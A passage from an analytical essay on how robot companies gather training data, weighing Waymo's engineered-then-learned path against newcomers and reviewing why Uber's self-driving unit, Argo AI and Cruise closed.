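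Most of the gap comes from the number of machines. Waymo has 30 times as many, but each car drives only about 67 hours a week, less than twice as long as a teleoperated robot works. The gap could grow quickly. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo wants to reach its planned 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it borrowed in October. If each car drove as much as Waymo's cars did in March, that fleet would collect more than 1.3 million hours a week.

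But some hours teach much more than others. Suppose a robot meets one situation an hour, drawn at random from K equally likely ones. After n hours, the number of different situations it has met is about

K × (1 − e^(−n/K))

If a packing robot meets one random situation an hour and only 200 are possible, it will have met about 199 of them after 1,000 hours, and the next 1,000 hours will add about one more. A robot that works in many different homes might have 100,000 possible situations. At the same rate, it would meet about 995 different ones in its first 1,000 hours and nearly as many new ones in the next 1,000. These numbers are made up, and real situations aren't equally likely, but new situations still become rare whenever a job is repetitive.

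While discussing the care that testing requires, Kevin Peterson of Bedrock told the Association for Advancing Automation about someone who walks a dog beside the highway between Dallas and Houston every day. People at all the trucking companies there know who it is. A fleet could record this person hundreds of times and still have learned about only one pedestrian.

The robots that tidied unfamiliar homes for Physical Intelligence learned partly from about 400 hours of recordings of similar robots. The 100 robots in the example above could record that much in four hours, but not in 100 homes, and the recordings were useful in large part because the homes varied.

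Repetition still helps make a robot reliable at a job it already knows. If a fault appears once in 10,000 hours, Waymo's fleet will run into it about 20 times a week, and the 100 robots about once every two and a half weeks.

An hour of teleoperation also provides different data from an hour of autonomous driving. The teleoperator demonstrates the task for the whole hour. Autonomous driving records the software's own mistakes, but its only human demonstrations come from other road users and are less useful.

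### Testing the four premises

Following Waymo's path makes sense only if an engineered system is ready for work before a learned one, as it was for Waymo, Tesla and Amazon. But Bedrock's excavators and the laundry robots that run on Physical Intelligence's models do paid work without ever having had hand-written rules for their tasks. Driverless cars are a harder case, and no company discussed here has yet shown that it can skip the engineered stage and run a driverless taxi service. Waymo and Tesla both had engineered systems before they carried passengers with nobody at the wheel, and Wayve, which never had one, still has drivers in its London cars.

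The engineered system also has to produce data or expertise that the company couldn't get more cheaply another way. For data, the evidence from these cases is mostly against this. Waymo's learned driver got most of its examples of good driving from people, and in a few days a small trial could have made as many picks as Amazon used for its first learned model. The case for expertise is stronger, because Waymo learned to release software and look after empty cars by doing both. But it learned these things by having a driver good enough to send out alone, and it could have learned them with a learned driver too.

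The learned system also has to need what the old system left behind, and outperform it. The only direct evidence comes from Amazon, where a learned ranking trained on picks chosen by hand-made rules beat those rules at the same job. Waymo and Tesla haven't published comparisons of their old and new drivers. Bedrock is a mixed case because it had no engineered excavator, but its founders had experience with Waymo's engineered system.

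Finally, other robots have to be in a similar position to Waymo's cars. Most have it easier in some ways and harder in others. Warehouse and laundry robots make less serious mistakes and can earn money sooner, so their builders have less need of a long engineered stage before the robots start learning from real work. But they have no equivalent of the millions of people who already drive. An engineered system can supply the missing examples if the task is narrow, as parcel picking is. Writing one that folds laundry well enough to produce useful examples would be much harder.

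### Collecting data or waiting for better AI

Google's project took 11 years to open driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix. A newcomer might have to repeat any time that Waymo spent collecting data and gaining experience, but not the time it spent waiting for better AI.

Recording the driving needn't take long. Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours of human driving, which a hundred cars, each on the road for 60 hours a week, could record in about 17 months. At an assumed $50 an hour for the car and driver, that would cost about $22 million. Sensors, labels and computing would cost extra, but $22 million is a small sum in this industry.

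Learning to operate without drivers took longer. About three years passed between Waymo's first regular driverless trips in Chandler and the start of its public service. This is the part a newcomer would most likely have to repeat, though Waymo may also have spent some of that time improving the software.

Much of the remaining time was probably spent waiting for breakthroughs. If Dolgov is right that a 2015 launch was impossible without them, hindsight alone wouldn't have made it possible to launch then.

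Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, made a similar point in the company's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). He told investors that putting driverless cars into wide use would take significant breakthroughs. He listed cheap and reliable sensors, software that could run on limited computing power, and neural networks that could learn to drive more safely than people even in complex cities.

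But Dolgov doubts that better AI lets a newcomer skip most of the work. When his interviewer, John Collison, asked whether Google had started too early, Dolgov said he didn't know. He recalled that with each new wave of AI, from image recognition to transformers to vision-language models, people had thought it was now the right time to start a self-driving company. He thinks there are "no silver bullets", and that these advances mainly change "that early part of the curve".

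He supported this with an engineering rule of thumb that each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much work as the one before. If reaching 90% takes one unit of work, reaching 99% takes another 10, 99.9% another 100 and 99.99% another 1,000, for a total of 1,111. A new model that gets a company to 99% with no work saves only 11 of those units, or about 1%.

The reduction in work would be much larger if better AI also made the later stages easier. If each nine took five times as much work as the one before instead of ten, the total would be 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 units, a reduction of 86%. Some of Dolgov's other remarks suggest something like this is happening. He called recent progress in AI "a massive boost" to simplifying Waymo's system, cutting its cost and expanding around the world, which are all late-stage problems. If the breakthroughs had affected only the early part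 of the curve, it is hard to see why a 2015 launch would have been impossible without them. His answers fit together best if the breakthroughs made the last few nines achievable but still slow to reach.

Sebastian Thrun, who started Google's project, roughly estimates that founders could rebuild their businesses about five times faster with what they know now. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *Seven lessons for every robotics founder from the ‘godfather of self-driving cars’* (2026), he says this is the most common answer when he asks other founders.

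By that estimate, Waymo's 11 years would shrink to a little over two, about as long as Bedrock took to start digging with empty cabs. The match is probably a coincidence. Bedrock had an easier job, better AI and its founders' hindsight, while Thrun's founders were imagining a second attempt at the same business. They were also guessing in conversation about their own companies, and nobody tested their guesses. Thrun is also loose with numbers elsewhere in the interview. He says Waymo is roughly 100 times safer than human drivers, but Waymo's own figures work out to about 20 times fewer serious crashes and between five and six times fewer crashes with injuries.

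His estimate also depends on whether a company has the hindsight. A founder who spent years at Waymo may know which mistakes to avoid, but a company without such people will have to repeat at least some of them.

### The companies that closed

Waymo gets much of the attention because it succeeded. Cruise, Argo AI and Uber's self-driving unit also spent years and huge sums on large engineered driving systems, and none survived as a robotaxi developer.

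In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a company led by Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's project. Chapman and Hull (2020) report in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that the unit was spending about $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021. Investors had been privately urging Uber to reconsider the unit, which had also struggled with Waymo's lawsuit and a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

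NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that Uber's software detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The car, travelling at 45 mph, was then about 110 metres away, and hard braking could have stopped it in less than 30 metres. But the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also designed the system not to brake in an emergency, relying on the operator to do so. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

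Argo AI closed in October 2022 because its owners no longer wanted to pay for it. Farley told investors that companies had put an estimated $100 billion or more into driverless cars and that nobody had found a profitable business model at scale. John Lawler, Ford's finance chief, said profits were "a long way out" (CBS News, *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*). Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its decision led Volkswagen to leave too (Fortune, 2022). Ford planned to move several hundred of Argo's staff to driver assistance, expecting the skills it built there to be essential for driverless cars later. Waymo considers this route from driver assistance to driverless cars a false summit.

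Cruise got much further, with driverless cars carrying passengers in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes how the Cruise car ran her over and stopped, but didn't detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

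The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Its grounds included that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). GM kept funding the robotaxis for another year. When it stopped, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). It didn't mention the crash, although losing the permits had set Cruise back while Waymo kept expanding.

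These failures show that an engineered stage isn't enough to produce a successful driverless service, but not that the stage was a mistake. The documented reasons for the failures are mostly money, safety management and lost trust, and a company that began with a learned driver could have failed for any of these reasons.

Waymo's success shows that a company can go from an engineered driver to a learned one and run a large driverless service, but we can't infer from it how likely another company is to succeed or which of Waymo's choices mattered. If we treat Waymo and the three companies that closed as four independent attempts with one success, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from less than 1% to about 81%. Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the four companies aren't a random sample.

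Waymo had an owner willing to keep paying, which Cruise, Argo and Uber's unit lacked. Dolgov credits Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Alphabet's leadership with the stamina to "go the distance", which let Waymo wait for the breakthroughs that Farley said were missing. Thrun thinks Waymo's ambition helped. He had favoured starting with a highway system built with a carmaker, but Page wanted a complete robotaxi, and the team turned down manufacturers who offered to license its technology. Thrun now argues that the incremental path is often harder because it attracts less money and talent. But Cruise, Argo and Uber's unit were also trying to build complete driverless cars, and they attracted plenty of both.
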